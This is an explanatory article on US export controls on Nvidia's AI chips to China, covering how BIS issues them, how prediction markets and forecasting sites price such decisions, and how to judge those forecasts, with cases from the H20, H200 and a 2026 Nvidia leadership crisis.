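# Prediction markets on US chip export controls and Nvidia's China sales

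## How US chip export controls are made and who forecasts them

An export control is a government rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such rules to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, to keep the best chips out of China. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Biden administration tightened the limits several times. The second Trump administration has tightened some and loosened others, often with little or no public warning.

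Billions of dollars of sales depend on these decisions, and people try to predict them. Some trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Others use forecasting platforms, which collect and combine people's probability estimates without any trading. Nvidia's shareholders are forecasting too, since what they will pay for shares depends partly on how much they expect the company to sell in China.

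### Reasons for the controls, and who decides

Advanced AI chips are "dual-use" goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the controls to worries that China's policy of military-civil fusion turns commercial chips to military use, and that China is building a chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims for the 2022 and 2023 rules: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and to limit the cost to American firms by letting them keep selling weaker chips.

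The last aim conflicts with the others, which causes much of the policy's instability. Somebody has to decide which chips are weak enough to export, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed products to fall just below the limit. After the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted its A100 and H100 chips, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those as well, and Nvidia then released the H20. The H200, the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, is by one estimate six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is more powerful still.

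The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 empowers the president to regulate exports of dual-use goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department office with a few hundred employees, keeps the list of controlled items, writes the rules and decides applications for export licences.

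BIS can review a licence application case by case or with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" the export. A chip "ban" is usually a licence requirement combined with this presumption, so the government can open the Chinese market to a chip by changing the standard of review, without lifting the licence requirement.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always write the rules it issues. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 2025 BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during tariff talks. In *BIS Export Controls* (2026), Miller & Chevalier's lawyers see a wider shift in this period from using export controls mainly for national security to using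 them as a tool of foreign policy. Forecasters therefore have to follow the trade negotiations at least as closely as they follow the Commerce Department.

Congress wrote the 2018 Act and can amend it. One bill, H.R. 6875, would forbid licences to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each licence by joint resolution. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet. The courts are a weaker check, because a chip company has little reason to challenge the terms of a licence it wants, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether anyone else has standing to sue.

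The Chinese government can also block sales, because an American licence does not oblige China to admit the chips. In July 2025, the same month Washington cleared the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about it. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves some foreign chips only if the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of domestic ones. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba and Tencent, but about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

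### Instruments, and how much warning each gives

A statute gives the most warning. Anyone can read a bill, count its sponsors and watch it pass or stall in each chamber.

Published rules give little warning of changes to export controls. In most fields, a US agency must propose a rule, take comments and then wait before the rule takes effect. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from these requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that exemption in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect on 15 January. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect four days after its release, and a 60-day comment period began afterwards. Leaks sometimes provide earlier warning. The Information's *Commerce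 Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cited two people familiar with the process, appeared before that rule's release.

The AI Diffusion Rule is an exception. It sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, and BIS published it in January 2025 but gave companies until May to comply. That left time for a new administration to announce that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it eighteen months later, in the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also publishes guidance on rules already in force. In June 2026, it confirmed that exporters need licences to supply Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

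BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) describes these "is informed" letters, which BIS sends when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use. The public finds out when the company tells its investors. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reports that Nvidia was told by letter on 26 August 2022 that it immediately needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before the first published rule. The 2023 rule gave the industry 30 days, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that BIS then told Nvidia to comply immediately.

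The H20 ban also began in private. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that officials told Nvidia of the licence requirement on 9 April 2025 and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed it on 15 April. For those six days, outsiders were still forecasting a decision that had already been made. Even Congress has found the practice opaque. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) asked the Commerce Secretary how BIS chose its recipients, and why some firms got carve-outs and grace periods when others did not.

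Decisions on individual licences also reach the public through company filings or the press, and they can matter less than the headlines suggest. Nvidia said in its February 2026 annual report that it had earned only about $60 million under the H20 licences granted in August 2025. Its first H200 licence, in February 2026, covered "small amounts" for named customers.

The government has twice sought payment in return for allowing chip sales to China. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20, and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, in return for 15% of the proceeds. The law forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration used an import tariff for the H200. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States before they go to China. A presidential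 proclamation of 14 January 2026 puts a 25% tariff on them when they enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of this arrangement open to argument. Forecasters had five weeks' notice of the 25% figure, because the president named it before the proclamation, but the 15% share surfaced in press reports.

Trump announced the H200 approval in a social media post on 8 December 2025. A presidential post can come at any hour and does not itself change regulations, but officials then work to put it into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the January rule as following from Trump's announcement. The rule came 36 days after the announcement and the first licence came in February, so "the H200 approval" may refer to any of several dates.

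### Main decisions, October 2022 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service dates the export control on the H20 to May 2025 and the licence to July, whereas Nvidia dates them to April and August. The table gives April for the control and lists the July clearance and the August licences separately.

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | BIS issues the first China-wide controls on advanced AI chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
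| 17 Oct 2023 | BIS extends the controls to the A800, H800 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Late Oct 2023 | BIS makes the new requirements immediate for Nvidia | Export Compliance Daily |
| 2 Dec 2024 | BIS restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | CSIS |
| 15 Jan 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Officials tell Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence (public on 15 Apr) | Fidelity |
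| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| Jul 2025 | Washington clears H20 sales to China | Congressional Research Service |
| Aug 2025 | BIS grants H20 licences; the government is to receive 15% of proceeds | Nvidia; Congressional Research Service |
| Sep 2025 | China's internet regulator in effect blacklists Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D | Congressional Research Service |
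| 8 Dec 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 Jan 2026 | BIS issues the rule for case-by-case review of the H200 (in force 15 Jan) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 14 Jan 2026 | Trump proclaims a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips | Congressional Research Service |
| Feb 2026 | BIS grants Nvidia a first, small H200 licence | Nvidia |
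| Jun 2026 | BIS confirms licence rules for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China | AsiaOne |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

### Where the forecasts come from

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Kalshi operates in the United States under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, and its customers trade in dollars. Polymarket developed as an offshore exchange where customers trade in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. On both, a trader posts an offer to buy or sell at a chosen price and waits for someone to accept it. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine whether the outcome is Yes or No.

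Manifold traders use play money and compete for standing on the site. Because any user can write a question, Manifold is a likely place to find one about a particular chip or an obscure bill. A formula adjusts the price after every trade, so a question shows a price even if only a handful of people have traded on it.

Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative don't involve trading. A Metaculus user enters a probability, such as 20%, and can revise it until the question closes. The site publishes a combined forecast, essentially a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each user on accuracy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the research organisation RAND, pools its forecasters' probabilities in a similar way and writes many of its questions for government readers. It began as a Georgetown University project called Foretell and was later called INFER, so older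 chip questions may appear under either name.

### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents and pays $1 if BIS licenses a certain chip by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. A buyer who thinks the chance of a licence is *p* expects a profit of *p* − 0.30 dollars. Anyone who believes the chance is above 30% therefore has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who believes it is lower has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles when buying and selling balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money can all keep the price away from what traders believe.

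A share price also contains a forecast, but less directly. If an Nvidia share would be worth $100 with no sales to China and $110 with unrestricted sales, investors who put the chance of unrestricted sales at 30% would pay about $103. Government permission would then raise the price by $7. If investors had thought permission 90% likely, they would already have been paying $109, and the same news would add only $1. The size of the jump therefore indicates how strongly investors expected the decision, but only if one knows what the Chinese sales are worth. No exchange quotes that value, so analysts have to estimate it.

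Real announcements are also harder to interpret than the example. When Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement in a filing in April 2025, its shares fell by more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. Investors had clearly not treated the restriction as certain. But Nvidia also warned in the filing of a $5.5 billion charge for the quarter, and its shares had been swinging since Trump's tariff announcement of 2 April, so the fall cannot be attributed to the policy change alone.

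## Matching a forecast to the event it was meant to predict

A headline that Nvidia can sell chips to China again may refer to a presidential post, a licence or a shipment, and these events can be months apart. Judging a forecast starts with finding out which event would have made it correct. The resolution criteria define that event, and the question's title can be misleading. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract and resolves questions on them alone. The background text on a question page only informs forecasters.

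### The stages of a loosening

A decision to loosen export controls can pass through seven stages:

1. Statement of intent: the president, an official or the company says that Washington will allow sales.
2. Formal rule: the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a change to its regulations, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.
3. Licence granted: BIS permits an exporter to supply particular customers.
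4. Beijing's permission: the Chinese authorities let those customers import the chips.
5. Shipment: the chips leave the supplier.
6. Delivery: the customer in China receives them.
7. Revenue: Nvidia records the sale in its accounts, which it publishes some weeks after each quarter ends.

Some decisions skip a stage. In 2025, for example, BIS could grant H20 licences without publishing a rule because it had imposed the licence requirement by letter. Customers can also place orders before either government has agreed to anything. The Metaculus question *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024) counted orders of American or allied AI chips. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and Metaculus resolved it Yes, but an order does not show that any chips were delivered.

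### One reversal, seven possible questions

The H20's return in the summer of 2025 shows how far the stages can diverge. On 14 July, Nvidia wrote on its blog that it was applying to sell the chip in China again and that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Fortune (2025) reported this as "approval", although Nvidia did not yet have a licence. According to Caixin's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Beijing two days later that Washington was still processing the licences and that no new orders had come in.

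On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Shortly afterwards, The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing* relayed a Reuters report that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of applications and that Nvidia still had no H20 licences. On 8 August an official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had begun issuing them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*. By 12 August the Chinese regulator had told more than a dozen firms to stop buying the H20, according to Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025).

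On 27 August, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. It added that $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips could ship in the quarter ending 26 October if "geopolitical issues" eased. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia put H20 sales for that quarter at about $50 million.

The table shows how seven questions about these events would have resolved at three deadlines.

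| Stage | What happened to the H20 | By 31 July | By 27 August | By 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Nvidia announces the government's assurance on 14 July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal rule | BIS publishes no rule to ease H20 sales | No | No | No |
| Licence granted | BIS grants licences in August | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing's permission | Regulator summons Nvidia, then tells firms to stop buying | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
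| Shipment | None under the new licences by 27 August | No | No | Unknown |
| Delivery | None under the new licences by 27 August | No | No | Unknown |
| Revenue | About $50 million by 26 October | No | No | Unknown |

Beijing's position is unclear because the regulator gave its instruction in a meeting with companies. Whether the instruction amounts to refusing permission depends on how the question defines permission. The September entries are unknown because Nvidia reports only a total for the quarter in its filing. Its sales under the licences took place between 28 August and 26 October, so nobody could have used the filing to resolve a question with a deadline of 30 September.

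Suppose that on 20 July a forecaster gave a 90% chance that Nvidia would "resume H20 sales to China" by 27 August. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. This forecast would score 0.01 if the question's criteria required a licence and 0.81 if they required a shipment.

Forecasts about different stages can also look inconsistent when they agree. If the chips cannot ship without a licence and Beijing's permission, then:

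P(shipment) = P(licence) × P(Beijing's permission, given a licence) × P(shipment, given both)

Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 90%, 40% and 80% gives about a 29% chance of a shipment. One market could show 90% and another 29% without their traders disagreeing. A shipment price above the licence price would be inconsistent if both questions had the same deadline and covered the same chips.

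Wording matters even for revenue, which looks like the easiest stage to verify. Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*. It did sell about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, so a question about "H20 revenue" and a question about "H20 revenue from China" would have had different answers. In the next quarter Nvidia took almost $3 billion from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, about sixty times its H20 sales. That total covers all its products, and Nvidia had only just switched from sorting revenue by billing location to sorting it by the location of customers' headquarters. The names of Nvidia's quarters can also mislead, because its financial year runs ahead of the calendar and its "third quarter of fiscal 2026"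 ended in October 2025.

Some question writers avoid these problems by specifying which stage of the export process counts. Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025) was to resolve No if any export licence was in effect on 31 August. The August licences met that condition, even though Nvidia had shipped nothing under them as of 27 August.

### Questions that went wrong

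The AI Diffusion Rule shows that an action can be announced more than a year before it takes legal effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department wrote on its website that it had "announced" the rule's rescission, but in the PDF of the same press release it wrote "initiated". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found a year later that only the decision not to enforce the rule was final. The rescission was still a plan, and the rule remained legally in effect.

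BIS sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS had also planned to complete the formal rescission by the end of the 2026 financial year on 30 September, seven weeks before the November rule took effect. A forecast that the government would "rescind the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025" was therefore correct if a press release counted, but not if the criteria required a change to the regulations.

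The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), question 1679, states in its background section that formal rescission was still incomplete more than five months after the announcement. The question covered new controls on frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models, between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026. A rule that took legal effect in that period would count even if enforcement came later. Controls already fully in effect would not count, nor would a control that applied to only one country or company.

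On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred non-US nationals from two of the AI company Anthropic's newest models, and it lifted the directive on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) describes the directive as an "is informed" letter and notes that it treated remote access to a model as a controlled release, contrary to the department's consistent past approach. The directive was an export control on frontier AI within the question's dates, but it could not produce a Yes because the question excluded controls on a single company. Someone who correctly foresaw that the government would restrict frontier models might therefore have lost points on question 1679.

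Definitions of the chips can also fail. Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* has a deadline of 1 April 2027 and has traded at 24%. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. The question's author first attributed the restrictions to the CHIPS Act, a 2022 statute that subsidises American chipmaking, then corrected the description to refer to BIS's export controls. The author offered to cancel the market because traders might expect a restriction to last longer if Congress had written it into law.

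A trader then asked what "top GPUs" meant. The author listed three acceptable definitions: chips typical of those used to train leading models in countries without restrictions, Nvidia's single best chip or one very close to it, and every chip then under restriction. The author had intended something like the last, but now leaned towards the single best chip because it fitted the title better. The author also regretted not being more precise.

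These definitions lead to different results for the H200, which Nvidia sold to China under licence in 2026. At the time of the exchange, the author considered the H100 to be Nvidia's best chip. Sales of the more capable H200 could be enough for a Yes if the H100 remains the standard, but not if "top" means the best chip on sale at the deadline, because the Blackwell generation is more powerful. The 24% price therefore can't be read directly as the chance that any particular chip will reach China.

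A question can also fail completely, as when Metaculus annulled its question 15549, on exports of controlled chips to China, in March 2025. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. The annulment therefore suggests a fault in the question rather than a lack of evidence about the chips. The site's rules describe three such faults: criteria that do not cover what happened, an assumption that proved false, and no clear way to resolve the question as No.

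It is unclear which of these faults led to the annulment, and all three are plausible for this subject. A question about "controlled chips" might not specify whether licensed sales count. The list of controlled chips also changed in October 2023. And finding one smuggled chip is enough to prove that an export occurred, but no source can rule out exports entirely.

About 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by their own AI system, and the expert found three that needed annulling because the necessary data were unavailable. A government shutdown had stopped one data collection, and the sources for the other two questions did not publish the required figures. Questions about chip deliveries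 carry the same risk, since neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government regularly reports when chips arrive.

Metaculus does not score annulled or ambiguous questions, so its accuracy record excludes them. It introduced annulment only in April 2023, so an older question labeled "Ambiguous" may be one that it would now annul.

### Two dates for every forecast

Once the event is clear, the next step is to choose which day's forecast to use. Plans for chip controls often leak, and forecasters can raise their estimates simply because they have read about a plan in a newspaper. It is therefore best to record both the last price before the first credible leak, which tests foresight, and the last price before the announcement, which tests only how well forecasters judged information that was already public.

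A contract might trade at 10% until a newspaper reports that officials are drafting a rule, then at 70% until BIS publishes it. Traders in this example thought the rule unlikely until the report came out, so quoting only the 70% would give them too much credit for predicting it.

A leak counts as credible if a reporter cites people with direct knowledge of a particular decision, or if the decision appears in an official document. General speculation by analysts does not count. Credible leaks can still mislead. BIS withdrew a draft in March 2026, and anyone who had taken it as a sign that formal rescission was weeks away would have forecast better by ignoring it. A fair assessment includes leaks that came to nothing, because counting only those that proved correct makes forecasters who believed the news look more accurate than they were.

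The dates of the first credible sign and the announcement also depend on which stage a question asks about. Nvidia's post of 14 July 2025 was the announcement for a question about a statement of intent, but the first credible sign for a question about licences. The announcement for the licence question was the report of 8 August. Manifold's August question opened after the July news, so it has no price from before the first sign.

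Many questions have this limitation because people write them in response to leaks. On Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) concerned Nvidia's A800 chip. Its background cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from late June 2023 that the government was considering new limits. The forecasts may show how well people judged that report, but not whether anyone expected the restrictions before it appeared.

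Time zone differences can make a price from before an announcement look like it came after, or the reverse. Nvidia published its July post late on a Monday evening in the United States, when it was already Tuesday in Beijing and in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Metaculus uses UTC unless a question specifies otherwise, but the criteria for RAND question 1679 use Eastern Time. A daily chart may therefore show prices from before and after the news under the same date.

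### When no question existed

Sometimes nobody had written a question before the leak, so an official or investor who needed a forecast that day would have found none. The market did not fail in such a case, since there was no price that could have been wrong.

A search should come before that conclusion, because a site's default listing may omit closed and annulled questions, and questions about chip controls may mention an agency or a statute without naming Nvidia. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended, but its site remains available as a read-only archive, which includes *How many of the top chipmakers in China* (2020), a question that drew 88 forecasters.

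If the search finds nothing, the right entry is "no forecast". Entering 50% or 0% would record a forecast that nobody had made. A price for another stage is no substitute, because traders who expected a licence may have had no view on whether Beijing would admit the chips.

Coverage should therefore be counted separately from accuracy. If the government made ten decisions and a site had pre-leak forecasts for three of them, the other seven came without a warning from the site, however good the three forecasts were. Those seven are unlikely to be a random sample, because people write questions about events they can already imagine. The decisions that surprised everyone are the most likely to be missing, so average accuracy on the existing questions will tend to overstate how much forecasters foresaw.

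## Deciding how much weight a price deserves

A quoted probability may come from thousands of traders or almost none, and headlines rarely show which. After checking that a market's question matches the right event, the next step is to look at the trading that produced its price.

### The order book behind a percentage

Polymarket and Kalshi list traders' outstanding offers in an order book. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread. The spread is often a cent or two in a busy contract.

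In April 2026 Polymarket had contracts on whether chip export bills would become law that year. One showed a 51% chance, with a bid of 16 cents, an ask of 86 cents and no trading that day. Another showed 50%, with a bid of 28 cents and an ask of 72. Both percentages were simply midpoints:

(16 + 86) / 2 = 51

(28 + 72) / 2 = 50

Neither number had to match any trader's belief. Buying Yes on the first bill at 86 cents is profitable on average only if its chance *p* of becoming law is above 86%. Betting against the bill by accepting the 16-cent bid amounts to buying No for 84 cents. The expected profit is (1 − *p*) − 0.84, or 0.16 − *p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 16%. A trader who put the chance between 16% and 86% therefore had no reason to accept either offer. The first order book was compatible with a 70-point range of opinion, and the second with a 44-point range.

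A trader who thought the chance was 30% could have narrowed the first spread by bidding 20 cents. Nobody did, which suggests a lack of interest in the contract more than evenly split opinion.

A nearly empty order book also pulls the displayed price towards 50%. When serious traders leave, the remaining offers tend to be opportunistic ones at the extremes, such as a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 99, whose midpoint is 50. If a bill stalls and traders lose interest, its displayed probability can therefore rise while its real chances fall. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the bill passes. It is better to report both the bid and the ask, or to enter "no forecast" if the gap is as wide as it was in April.

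Some displays use the price of the last trade instead of the midpoint. At least two people agreed to that price, but they may have done so weeks ago. A last trade from before a new rule or a committee vote doesn't show how traders judged that news, so the date of the trade matters as much as the price.

### Volume, open interest and waiting time

Volume is the total amount of trading since a contract opened, while open interest is the number of contracts people still hold. If two traders pass one contract back and forth ten times, they create a volume of ten and an open interest of one. Recent volume helps show whether a price is current, and open interest shows how much money still depends on the outcome. Sites also count volume differently, so trading a 13-cent contract that pays $1 may add either 13 cents or $1 to the reported volume.

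Neither figure shows how many people traded. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader 'Kenobi' makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) reports that Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, made $928,000 on one Nvidia bet. A trader with that much money can set a price almost alone. That trader may well be right, but the price is then closer to one person's opinion than to a crowd's.

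Distant deadlines distort prices in a different way, because traders have to tie up money until the contract resolves. Suppose that in April a bill has a 1% chance of becoming law by 31 December, but Yes trades at 3 cents. A trader who buys No for 97 cents would get back 99 cents on average, a gain of 2 cents. In a savings account paying 4% a year, the same 97 cents would earn about 2.6 cents over those eight months. Unless the exchange pays interest on the position, traders have no good reason to correct the price. A price of 2 or 3 cents on a distant deadline may therefore mean only that the event is very unlikely.

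### A price fall read as a verdict on policy

Prediction Hunt's May 2026 article *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%* shows what can happen when a writer skips these checks. The website, which offers tools for prediction-market traders, reported that the chance of a chip export licensing bill becoming law in 2026 had fallen from 42% to 29% in three days. It attributed the fall to a "policy collapse," citing the Commerce Department's withdrawal of a draft licensing framework and a complaint by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that export controls had cut the company's share of the Chinese market to zero.

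The 29% was the average of 24% on Kalshi and 34% on Polymarket. The article gives no volume, bid or ask for either contract. In an order book like the one from April, with quotes of 16 and 86 cents, one new offer to sell at 34 cents would lower the midpoint from 51 to 25. If Kalshi's price stayed the same, the two-site average would fall by 13 points without any trades, which is the same drop the article reported. It is unknown whether this happened in May, and readers can't rule it out from the article.

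When a ten-point gap between Kalshi and Polymarket persists, wide spreads, small offers or different resolution criteria are likelier explanations than the "real disagreement among traders" that Prediction Hunt saw in this one. If both contracts had the same rules and anyone could trade at the quoted prices, a trader could have bought Yes on Kalshi for 24 cents and No on Polymarket for 66. One of the two would pay $1, so the trader would make 10 cents, less fees, at no risk. In a liquid market, such trades usually close a gap that large quickly.

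The resolution criteria matter here because the article treats any of the several bills it names as enough for a Yes. The strongest case for a Yes is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, but that bill covers rented chips, and a contract on export licensing might not count it.

The explanation for the fall is also doubtful. If the article is referring to the draft rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew on 13 March, the news was about two months old when the price fell. According to the article, the withdrawal could also help the bills, since Congress would have more reason to act if the executive did not. Because the withdrawal could push the price either way, it is weak evidence of why the price fell. The contract also depended only on whether Congress would pass a law by 31 December, so someone who thought export controls were a great success could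 still sell Yes because the Senate was running out of time.

Prediction Hunt gives 29% as roughly 3.4 to 1 against, but the correct odds are about 2.4 to 1 (71 divided by 29). The 3.4 figure is the total payout per dollar staked, including the stake itself.

### Whether more money fixes the problem

The chip-law contracts may have been too small to produce a good forecast. Nvidia's leadership crisis of November 2026 offers a test of whether more money would have helped. The crisis resembled an export control decision because a few people decided in private, under pressure from the president, and reversed a decision they had just made.

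A scandal over Huang's private life broke on 8 November. The next day, Polymarket traders put the chance that Nvidia would announce his departure by the end of the year at 16%, on more than $305,000 of volume (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*). He resigned three days later. Ian Buck, a longtime Nvidia executive, was the favourite to succeed him that day, with a 37% chance on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite*).

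Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* opened the day Huang resigned and had $453,673 of volume two days later. For a return by 30 November, traders could buy Yes at 6.8 cents and No at 95.3 cents, equivalent to a 4.7-cent bid for Yes. The midpoint was about 5.8%, and the spread was 2.1 cents, compared with 70 and 44 cents in the chip-law contracts. The money traded had clearly made the price more precise. But the spread was still wide relative to such a low price, since a buyer paid 45% more than a seller received.

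Polymarket suggests on the contract's page that this volume helps keep the odds well informed, but the following week showed the limits of that claim. By Sunday 22 November, Polymarket also had a much larger contract on who would be Nvidia's next chief executive. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that this contract gave Buck about 13% and Huang about 11% that evening. That night, Trump called on social media for Huang to be reinstated. Nvidia's board reinstated him on Monday morning, 11 days after the resignation, and his price went to 97%.

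Volume on the contract topped $11 million, but Grigera Naón gave that total a few hours after the announcement. It may include a rush of late trades, so it does not show how much money supported the 11% price on Sunday evening. Still, the total was about 36 times the volume on Huang's departure two weeks earlier, and the forecast was slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.79 for the 11% compared with 0.71 for the earlier 16%.

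Traders on Kalshi did little better. A contract on whether Trump would publicly call for the reinstatement drew more than $330,000 in trading, and traders put the chance that he would do so before December at 20%. After Trump's post, the price rose only to 74% before the contract resolved Yes, perhaps because traders were unsure that the post met the criteria. A smaller contract offered three types of successor, with an external hire at about 57%, an internal one at 33% and Huang himself at 16%. Only one of these could happen, but the prices add up to 106%. Some of the excess may come from quotes taken at slightly different times, but a total far from 100% is another sign that individual prices are imprecise.

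One surprise does not prove that 11% was wrong, because events with an 11% chance should happen about one time in nine, and journalists write about the times they do. That month, traders on the same exchanges had correctly forecast that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress, although they missed the results of the Texas governor's race and South Carolina's Senate race. Election traders have polls, past results and early returns, while traders betting on Nvidia's board had very little comparable evidence. Greater liquidity makes a price a better measure of what traders believe, but it does not give them more information.

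### The accounts that bet on Huang

Some traders may have had better information. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each account bought but not who owns it. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses such records, flagged 16 accounts that had bet only on Nvidia contracts. Five received deposits on 16 November and the other eleven on the morning of the announcement, and each began betting within minutes. Together they made more than $340,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *'Suspicious' Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO's Return* (Verbalaitis, 2026). One of them spent nearly $2,700 and collected more than $49,000.

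The pattern justifies an investigation, but the accounts may have had 16 unrelated owners, because Bubblemaps grouped them by similar trading patterns and not by payments between them. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang's Nvidia Return* (2026) notes that public records confirm individual bets but not that the traders had inside information.

The timing is also less damning than it first appears. The account that made $49,000 started betting after 2 a.m. on Monday, when Trump had already made his post. A return by 30 November then cost 3 cents, and a return by the end of the year cost 10. Anyone who had read the post and thought Nvidia would listen to the president could have found those prices cheap. The same goes for the other accounts that received their money that morning. The five older accounts preceded the post, but by 14 November an open letter from employees, alumni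 and shareholders was already calling for Huang's return.

A big news story attracts new customers, and many of them probably bet on nothing else. To judge how unusual the 16 accounts were, one would also need to know how many new accounts bet against Huang and lost, because a search that starts from the winners will always find people with good timing.

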